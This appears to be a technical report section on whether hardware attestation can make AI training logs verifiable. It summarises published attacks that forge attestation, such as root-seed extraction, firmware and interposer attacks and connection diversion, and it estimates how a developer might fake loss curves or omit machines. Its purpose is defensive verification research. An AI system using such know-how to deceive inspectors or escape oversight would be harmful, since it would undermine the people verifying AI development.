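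*Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes a software-only attack on the way AMD's security processor sets up SEV-SNP when a server starts. The attack needs no interposer, but the attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, as an AI developer with its own servers does.

During start-up, the security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. Mior leaves part of this table unprotected, but start-up still appears to finish normally. In one test, the team read and changed a confidential VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, and the processor signed reports describing the harmless one. They tested only one chip, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, but think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable.

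This is in scope for AMD, because SEV-SNP is supposed to work even when an attacker controls the BIOS. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the full platform firmware in December.

Software attacks are easier to repair than physical ones, but new ones keep appearing. Mior is one of a family of attacks that corrupt the connections inside AMD's processors. Fabricked, an earlier member, could also forge attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a 100 per cent success rate. *BreakFAST* (2026) describes another way to fake attestation. A fourth attack, *Staleus*, doesn't apply to Intel TDX, which has no comparable security processor as its root of trust.

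*Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Intel and AMD had disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. If the inspector insists on every security update during a training run that lasts months, the developer may have to interrupt the run several times. If the inspector waits until the end, part of the signed log will come from software with publicly known flaws.

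### A root secret from older AMD chips

Even a strict policy on updates works only if the developer can't lie about which firmware version is running. AMD designed SEV-SNP's signing keys to prevent that. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and the chip hashes it repeatedly to produce a different seed for each firmware version. In simplified form, where *K_v* is the seed for version *v*:

*K*₂₅₅ = root seed

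*K*_(*v*−1) = H(*K_v*)

Firmware at version 5 receives *K*₅. It can hash that to get *K*₄, but it can't work backwards to *K*₆ because nobody can reverse the hash function. A developer who breaks into old firmware at version 0 gets only *K*₀, so an inspector who requires version 5 or later will reject the resulting signature. (The actual design repeats this for several layers of firmware.)

This protection fails if someone learns the root seed, because they can compute every other seed from it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, but doesn't have to open the server. With the seed, they can forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released.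 Other researchers had already extracted such seeds in 2021, but with a physical attack that disturbed the chip's power supply.

The attack runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor, using a flaw that AMD first disclosed in 2021, and then extracts the seed. AMD issued a security brief on the first step. On the second, it replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack starts from a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

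That reply isn't convincing, because the versioned keys contained the 2021 flaw by letting an attacker who exploited it sign only as the old firmware. Extracting the root seed removes that limit. The chip's first boot code is permanent, so Shen and Qin conclude that the original flaw will remain exploitable. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the first part of the attack. An inspector can avoid the problem by refusing all attestation from Milan chips, which seems a reasonable restriction.

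### Connections that end at the wrong machine

An inspector can also receive a genuine report and still end up connected to the wrong server. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the encryption used for ordinary web connections, so that a client can check a server's software before sending it anything. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a *diversion attack* on this setup, which silently redirects the connection to a compromised machine after the client has verified a legitimate one. The researchers examined seven ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

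The weakness affects products including Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, and the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. One of the resulting vulnerabilities has a high severity rating. A standards group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is adding formal verification to its work on the protocol, but verification can't remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Signed logs should be less vulnerable than live connections, because an inspector who checks every signature against the run key in the quote can accept the file from any machine. Information that the inspector sends is at greater risk. For example, an inspector might use an attested connection to tell the logging agent which 60 steps they plan to recompute. If the connection leads to the developer's machine, the developer can carry out those steps correctly and falsify others. The inspector should therefore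 choose the steps only after the developer has published hashes of the whole segment. CENSUS's method would also need a closer look, because the GPU's attestation result comes back over an attested connection.

### Revoking keys and listing machines

Supporters of attestation have several good replies to these attacks, but each reply works against only some of them.

| Attack | Revoking the key | Updating the server | What a physical inspection might find |
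|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Works once somebody knows about the theft | Can't fix existing Intel CPUs | An interposer, until the developer removes it |
| DDRop | Works only by excluding the whole server | Interposers are outside both vendors' promises | An interposer, until the developer removes it |
| Mior | Works only by excluding the whole server | AMD has issued firmware | A modified BIOS |
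| Milan root seed | Works once somebody knows about the theft | Can't change the permanent boot code | Modified firmware, until the developer restores it |

A stolen key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft, and a developer who stole the key from its own server has no reason to report it. Suppose an inspector learns in September that a developer extracted a key at some point that year. A public log can show that a signed curve existed in March, but not that the key was still safe then. The inspector would have to doubt every log from that server since someone outside the company could last confirm that the server was intact.

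A list of approved machines is more useful. Chuang and colleagues recommend letting users accept only particular CPUs in locations known to be secure, and some blockchain projects are introducing such lists. An Intel quote contains an identifier unique to the CPU, so an inspector could record the identifiers when the servers arrive and reject quotes from any other CPU. The developer then couldn't use a key from a spare server bought second-hand.

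The list also makes large frauds harder. Without it, a single stolen key could sign quotes for a whole cluster. If the inspector expects 1,250 different identifiers from 1,250 servers, the developer has to attack each server whose log they want to forge.

### Tampering with thousands of servers

The cost of parts wouldn't stop a large developer. A cluster with 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 servers at eight GPUs each, and putting one DDRop board in every server would cost just under $200,000 in total. If each board took 10 minutes to install, one technician could finish in about 26 working days. These figures are optimistic for the attacker, because keeping a thousand altered servers running would be harder than a laboratory demonstration on one. But even at 50 times the price, the boards would cost far less than the GPUs.

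The risk of discovery is a better deterrent. If the developer has altered 125 of the 1,250 servers, an inspector who opens 60 at random has a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one altered server. Technicians might also talk, and altering more servers takes more work by more people. This supports Petrie and Aarne's view that a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the hardware.

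Random inspections are much less likely to catch a small fraud. If the developer alters only one server, an inspector who opens 60 has a 4.8 per cent chance of choosing it, and the developer may already have removed the interposer. The developer no longer needs TEE.fail's equipment after obtaining the key. With DDRop, the developer could obtain one false quote at the start of a run, keep a copy of the run key, and then shut the server down and remove the board.

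An inspector can make the second trick harder by asking for new quotes at unpredictable times. The board would then have to stay in place, because nobody can pull it out from between a CPU and its memory without stopping the server. New quotes don't help if the developer has already stolen the attestation key. To guard against this theft, the inspector needs to prevent or detect the first intrusion, for example by sealing the servers in enclosures before the developer has been alone with them.

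Inspection is also less reassuring when a state is the suspect. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during shipping and legally compelled access among the ways an attacker could install an interposer. A government could arrange either, and its technicians would have good reason not to disclose it.

Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD has started adding physical protection to some of its silicon. The work appears to concern AMD's Versal chips, not its server CPUs. Similar protection in servers would help against someone who cuts into the processor, but it wouldn't by itself stop an interposer, which sits outside the chip.

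### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

If a developer rents its servers, a cloud company has physical custody of them. Rezabek and colleagues' Proof of Cloud system uses that company as a second root of trust, alongside the chip's manufacturer. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM in the server, and the inspector accepts the VM's quote only if the measurements in it agree with those from the TPM. This agreement shows that the VM is in that company's data centre.

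Without the system, a dishonest developer could combine a quote from a machine on its own premises with TPM evidence from a rented one. A formal proof shows that the system prevents such combinations under its assumptions. The system was built on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. It doesn't yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, which can't produce the record the method requires of software that loads after the VM has launched.

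Rezabek and colleagues' main assumption is that the cloud company is a disinterested party that would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible when a large provider serves a small customer, but less so if the provider owns part of the developer or the developer is its largest customer. A developer that trains in its own data centre can prove only that it, the party under suspicion, controls the servers.

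For rented servers, proof of location is probably the best available defense against TEE.fail and DDRop, because it keeps the person who benefits from a forged log away from the memory modules. It protects less against Mior, which needs no physical access. If the developer rents whole physical servers, the cloud company would have to keep control of the BIOS.

### Signatures that have to last

Inspectors may want to consult a training log many years after the run, for instance if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability. By then, someone may have found a way to forge the type of signature the log uses. AMD's attestation keys use ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break.

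An archive can prepare for quantum attacks on ECDSA by dating each log and countersigning it with a post-quantum signature, which is designed to resist such attacks, while the original signature is still secure. If someone breaks ECDSA in 2032, a log that the archive countersigned in 2027 will still be distinguishable from a later forgery. The archive also has to countersign the CPU's quote and its certificates, because they tie the run key to the attested hardware.

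### A test with the hardware in hand

Researchers have forged attestation on one server in a laboratory. Supporters of attested VMs can fairly answer that nobody has publicly forged the logs of a large training run while an inspector was checking for tampering. An experiment could settle whether this is possible.

An independent team would take the developer's role and keep 100 current servers, with the latest firmware, for six months, with a realistic budget and full physical access. The inspector would list the servers on delivery, seal them, request attestation quotes at random times and open a few servers without warning. The team would then submit logs for 20 training runs, tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to carry out the run or invent its loss curve. The inspector would have to say which logs were real.

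Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time, so such a score would be good evidence that the inspector can detect forgeries. The inspector should judge each log twice, once from the signatures and quotes alone and once with the results of the physical checks. Given the published attacks, the first score will probably be close to chance. The second score matters more and should cover some runs on one server and others on all 100. If the team can forge the small runs but gets caught on the large ones, attestation with inspections is good enough for frontier training on a developer's own machines. If the team can also forge the large ones, an inspector should give a signed loss curve from those machines no more weight than an unsigned one.

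## Whether attested logging works across a training cluster, and what it costs

The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, but the systems researchers have built to attest training, such as PAL\*M, used only one. Even if an inspector has sealed every server and trusts its attestation reports, covering a large run would require GPUs to exchange data without exposing it to the host, both within a server and between servers. NVIDIA has mostly solved this within a server, though for exchanges between servers there are plans but hardly any measurements.

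### From one GPU to eight

NVIDIA's original confidential mode gave each VM a single GPU. GPUs that train a large model together exchange data constantly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, which runs through switch chips in the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe two further modes for this kind of work. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100.)

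| Mode | GPUs in one confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | None over NVLink | Not in use |
| Protected PCIe, on Hopper | All 8 in the server | Unencrypted | Belong to the VM, which can attest them |
| Multi-GPU, on Blackwell | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Encrypted | The host controls them |

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption on Hopper to improve performance. A remote attacker can't reach those links, but a developer who owns the server could open it and try to change the data passing between GPUs. That would be difficult because the links are very fast and run across a circuit board. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, which is a clear improvement for an inspector.

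Confidential computing can span several NVIDIA GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur listed both multi-GPU modes in August 2025, although the Blackwell software took longer to arrive. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user complains that NVLink doesn't appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and a later post confirms that eight B200s work with the 590 driver. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relied on an older source when it wrongly described multi-GPU confidential computing as unsupported in April 2026.

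The April paper also argued that the technology was unsuitable for attesting whole frontier runs until it worked across a cluster, and that objection still applies.

### What the B300 measurements found

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran the same tests with confidential mode on and off, using a server with eight B300s (recent Blackwell GPUs). They used Intel TDX to protect the VM.

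| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices (trillion operations per second) | 1,573.7 | 1,569.8 | 0.998 |
| Access to the GPU's own memory (GB/s) | 3,156 | 2,879 | 0.912 |
| CPU to GPU, one context (GB/s) | 55.5 | 11.3 | 0.203 |
| GPU to CPU, one context (GB/s) | 57.4 | 12.1 | 0.211 |
| CPU to GPU, best result with several processes (GB/s) | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.615 |

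Confidential mode hardly affects calculation, because the GPU's memory is behind a firewall and needs no encryption. But data moving to or from the CPU has to go through the encrypted staging buffer, and all the transfers in a context (the set of GPU resources that belongs to one running program) share a few secure channels. Programs normally speed up small transfers by issuing many at once, but this barely helps in confidential mode. A 32-byte copy from the GPU took 40 microseconds on its own and 39 when 16 queues were sending copies. With the mode off, the time fell from 17 microseconds to 13.

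Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, because Yin and Wang had the server only for a limited time. The difference between 0.998 and 1 therefore means little. The fivefold drop in transfer speed is much more convincing, especially since Yin and Wang found similar speeds on an H200 and on another Blackwell GPU.

They also measured 510 GB/s between two GPUs in one confidential VM, about 45 times the speed from CPU to GPU. In another test, two VMs ran at the same time on separate pairs of GPUs, and each could see only its own pair. They successfully started a VM with four GPUs, which reported healthy links, but did not run a computation on it. A bug in the host's software prevented the test with eight GPUs. They did not test the collective operations that training uses to combine results from many GPUs, or measure how much NVLink encryption slows traffic.

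The application tests cover inference, the use of a finished model, and not training. Throughput fell by 13 to 27 per cent on most of the heavier text-generation tests. In the most closely studied case, a 26 per cent drop came almost entirely from small copies to the GPU, which took 1.39 milliseconds each instead of 0.03. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 per cent of the lost performance on a similar test.

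Other inference results vary widely with the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports an overhead of 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured B200s and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent for one model on B300s. An earlier study, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), made a single H100 switch repeatedly between models, so it had to keep loading weights through the slow channel. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without confidential mode.

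These results matter for reward curves because reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference. The model has to generate the attempts that the reward function scores, and developers often copy updated weights to the GPUs that do this. Yin and Wang's confidential VM took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with standard software, but 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loader to use several contexts. A developer who switched to confidential mode without similar changes could lose a lot of time.

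### The software that programs the switches

On a B300 server, a host program called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into partitions before the VMs start. The test server had 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each, and eight with one each. Fabric Manager also sets the switches' routing tables, which determine where each GPU's NVLink traffic can go.

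Software in the VM can check the CPU's quote, the GPUs' reports and whether the links appear healthy, but not which Fabric Manager program the host ran, how the developer configured it or what the routing tables contain. Yin and Wang call this a remaining gap in attestation. Hopper's whole-server mode leaves a smaller gap because its attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

For a cloud customer, the main danger is that traffic might reach somebody else's GPU. A developer has no reason to steal its own gradients, so an inspector should worry more about whether the host can change them. NVLink encryption ought to prevent such changes even if the routing tables are wrong, as long as each GPU shares its keys only with other attested GPUs. The inspector would need NVIDIA to explain how that key exchange works and what role Fabric Manager has in it.

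Requiring all eight GPUs in a server to belong to the same VM is a sensible precaution, because the switches then have no GPU outside the VM to send traffic to, unless the developer has altered the hardware. Large training runs normally use whole servers anyway, so this rule would barely restrict them.

Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own attested VM and signing the routing tables. An inspector could then compare the tables with the list of GPUs in the run.

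### Training on several GPUs

When GPUs train copies of the same model on different data, they have to average their gradients at every step. A common method is a *ring all-reduce*. Each GPU divides its gradient into pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. Once every piece has gone around the ring, the GPUs circulate the totals so that each one has the full result. If the links are encrypted, the sending GPU has to encrypt the data on every pass and the receiving GPU has to decrypt it.

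Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated the cost before NVIDIA had released the necessary drivers. They wrote their own encryption software for the GPUs and added it to ordinary training. For *n* GPUs and *k* all-reduces per step, they count the encryption and decryption operations as

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, performs 142 all-reduces per step, so four GPUs need 1,704 of these operations. Its training slowed by a factor of 41.6, compared with an average of 8.7 across six models. Sending gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced GPT2-XL's slowdown to a factor of 3.0.

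Measurements on real hardware are far more encouraging. The B200 benchmark includes training on eight GPUs in one server.

| Model | Time per step, mode off | Time per step, mode on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

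(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text.)

According to the benchmark, all of the extra time comes from encrypted communication between GPUs. These results differ from the emulation mostly because Blackwell has dedicated circuits for NVLink encryption, while Lee and colleagues had to use general-purpose software. They also trained GPT2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the communication. Their result is still a useful warning for systems without dedicated encryption hardware.

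The benchmark gives only one time for each training configuration, so repeated runs would make the B200 figures stronger. In its communication test, all-reduce speed on four GPUs fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a drop of 16 per cent, but the benchmark lists the drop as 10 per cent. I would therefore treat 10 to 13 per cent as a rough estimate for 16-bit training on one server.

### Beyond one server

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of confidential training across several servers. According to the B200 benchmark, such training is likely to be slower because confidential mode blocks the direct access to GPU memory that network cards normally have in a training cluster. A gradient has to go from a GPU to its own server's CPU, across the network to another server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. Both CPU–GPU transfers use the slow encrypted channel.

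Yin and Wang's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose each server trains a full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, with gradients of two bytes per parameter. The gradients total 140 GB, or 17.5 GB for each of the server's eight GPUs. In a large ring, each GPU sends about twice its share, or 35 GB, and receives the same amount.

| CPU-to-GPU speed | Time to receive 35 GB |
|---|---|
| 55.5 GB/s, mode off | 0.6 s |
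| 34.2 GB/s, mode on with several processes | 1.0 s |
| 11.3 GB/s, mode on with one context | 3.1 s |

Confidential mode would add between 0.4 and 2.5 seconds to each step, which would lengthen a five-second step by 8 to 50 per cent. Training software could hide some of the delay by calculating while the data moves. But the estimate assumes that all eight GPUs can reach these speeds at once, and it leaves out the time spent encrypting traffic between the servers.

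Trusted I/O could remove most of this delay by letting GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected environment. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support Trusted I/O.

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protected environment from a server to a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA describes it as the first trusted execution environment at that scale. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system encrypts data on the links within the rack. The programme for CC Summit (2026) lists a June talk on NVIDIA's method for connecting several machines and on the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. A run on 8,000 GPUs would need 112 of these racks, so the inspector would still have to connect evidence from many separate systems.

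A useful experiment would be to train the same model on two servers with confidential mode on and off, then repeat the test with 4, 8 and 16. The overhead is unlikely to prevent attested training on a large cluster if it stays near 13 per cent, but if it rises towards 50 per cent, most developers will probably wait for Trusted I/O.

### The cost of signing a metric

Copying and signing the metrics takes almost no time by comparison. Suppose a training step takes five seconds, and the logging agent copies ten numbers from the GPU after each one, including the loss and the gradient norm. At 40 microseconds per copy, the copying takes 0.4 milliseconds, or 0.008 per cent of the step. The agent could reduce this further by packing all ten numbers into one copy.

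| Source of delay | Per step | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copying ten metrics | 0.4 ms | 4 seconds |
| Signing every 100 steps, at 4.84 ms per signature | 0.05 ms on average | 0.5 seconds |
| Confidential mode on one eight-GPU server | 500 to 650 ms | 1.4 to 1.8 hours |

The run would take about 14 hours without any of these delays. If a training run costs $100 million and the cost rises in proportion to its length, copying the metrics adds about $8,000, while confidential mode adds $10 million to $13 million. The cost of hashing the training data falls between the two, at about 6 per cent in PAL\*M's test with GPT-2 and less for larger models.

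A developer that already uses confidential mode to protect its weights could therefore add signed metrics with very little extra overhead. If a developer would turn the mode on only for the inspector, it could reasonably argue for spot checks on ordinary servers instead.

The copies can cause a further delay unless the programmer prevents it. Training software often prepares the next step while the GPU is still busy, but under confidential mode a copy makes the CPU program wait, even if the program requested a background copy. Yin and Wang dealt with this in their inference software by having a separate thread do the waiting, which took about 30 lines of code. A logging agent could do the same.

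Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. An inspector therefore can't use those counters to check whether the GPU's activity fits a signed loss curve. NVIDIA's development mode turns them back on, but an inspector should reject a GPU in that mode. The B200 benchmark reports that one of the usual GPU timing functions can return negative durations, so a log of training speed should use a different clock.

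### A loss averaged over 1,000 machines

The loss on a large run's training curve is usually an average. If machine *i* processes *n_i* tokens with an average loss of ℓ_*i*, the loss for the whole step is

*L* = (*n*₁ℓ₁ + *n*₂ℓ₂ + … + *n_N*ℓ_*N*) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n_N*)

One machine typically receives the average loss for the whole cluster and writes it to the log. Suppose 1,000 machines process equal amounts of text and the average loss is 2.31. If only the machine that writes the log has an attested logging agent, the agent signs a number that depends on 999 other machines the inspector knows nothing about.

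Attesting all 1,000 machines would help, but the way they combine their losses also matters. If each machine adds its loss to a running total and passes it on, the total should be 1,155 after 500 machines. A dishonest machine could subtract 100 at that point, and the final average would be 2.21 instead of 2.31. Nobody could tell from the total that anything was wrong, or which machine was responsible.

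Having each machine sign its own loss is safer. This type of loss can't be negative, so a developer who has forged attestation on one machine can lower the average by at most 0.0023, by reporting a loss of zero. To lower it by 0.1, they would have to falsify the losses from at least 44 machines.

Leaving machines out is another way to cheat. If 50 of the 1,000 machines have a loss of 4.40, omitting them lowers the average loss from 2.31 to 2.20, even though every remaining value is true. The signed record for each step would therefore need to contain the following.

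| Contents | What they let the inspector check |
|---|---|
| The inspector's nonce for the run, and the step number | That the record belongs to this run and step |
| A hash of the list of approved machines and their run keys | Which machines should have contributed |
| Each machine's loss, token count and batch hash | The average, and whether any batch appears twice |
| Each machine's signature | That nobody changed its values afterwards |
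| A list of missing machines, with reasons | Whether the average leaves out inconvenient results |
| The rule for combining the values | That the developer used the same calculation throughout |

At about 200 bytes per machine, the records would take 200 kilobytes per step and 2 gigabytes over 10,000 steps. The developer could combine each step's records in a Merkle tree and publish only the 32-byte root. The inspector could later ask for machine 617's record, check it against the root with about ten hashes, and recompute that machine's loss.

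The rule for combining values depends on the metric. For instance, the agent has to calculate the gradient norm from the combined gradient, because the inspector can't reconstruct it from the machines' separate norms. If two machines have gradients with norms of 3 and 4, their average gradient has a norm of 3.5 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0.5 when they point in opposite directions.

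A developer can easily distort the average reward by leaving out attempts. Suppose a coding agent receives one point for each attempt that passes its tests. If it passes on 700 of 1,000 attempts, the average reward is 0.7. If the developer discards 200 failed attempts as technical errors, the average rises to 0.875. The record should therefore count every attempt the agent started, including those that crashed.

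Some machines affect the loss without reporting one. In *pipeline parallelism*, which Lee and colleagues describe, each GPU holds a different segment of the model and passes its results to the next. If 1,000 machines work in groups of ten, with one segment per machine, only the last machine in each group calculates a loss. Each step then produces 100 losses, each dependent on ten machines. The last machine's signature is convincing only if the other nine also ran approved software, so the record needs to identify the whole group.

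The machines would also have to check one another's attestation before exchanging data, and accept messages only from keys on the approved list. This could make large runs fragile. If each of 1,000 machines has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing its checks at the start, the chance that they all pass is only 37 per cent. Machines will also fail during a long run. The developer needs a way to replace a failed machine without stopping the other 999, and the log should record each replacement's attestation before it contributes to the loss.
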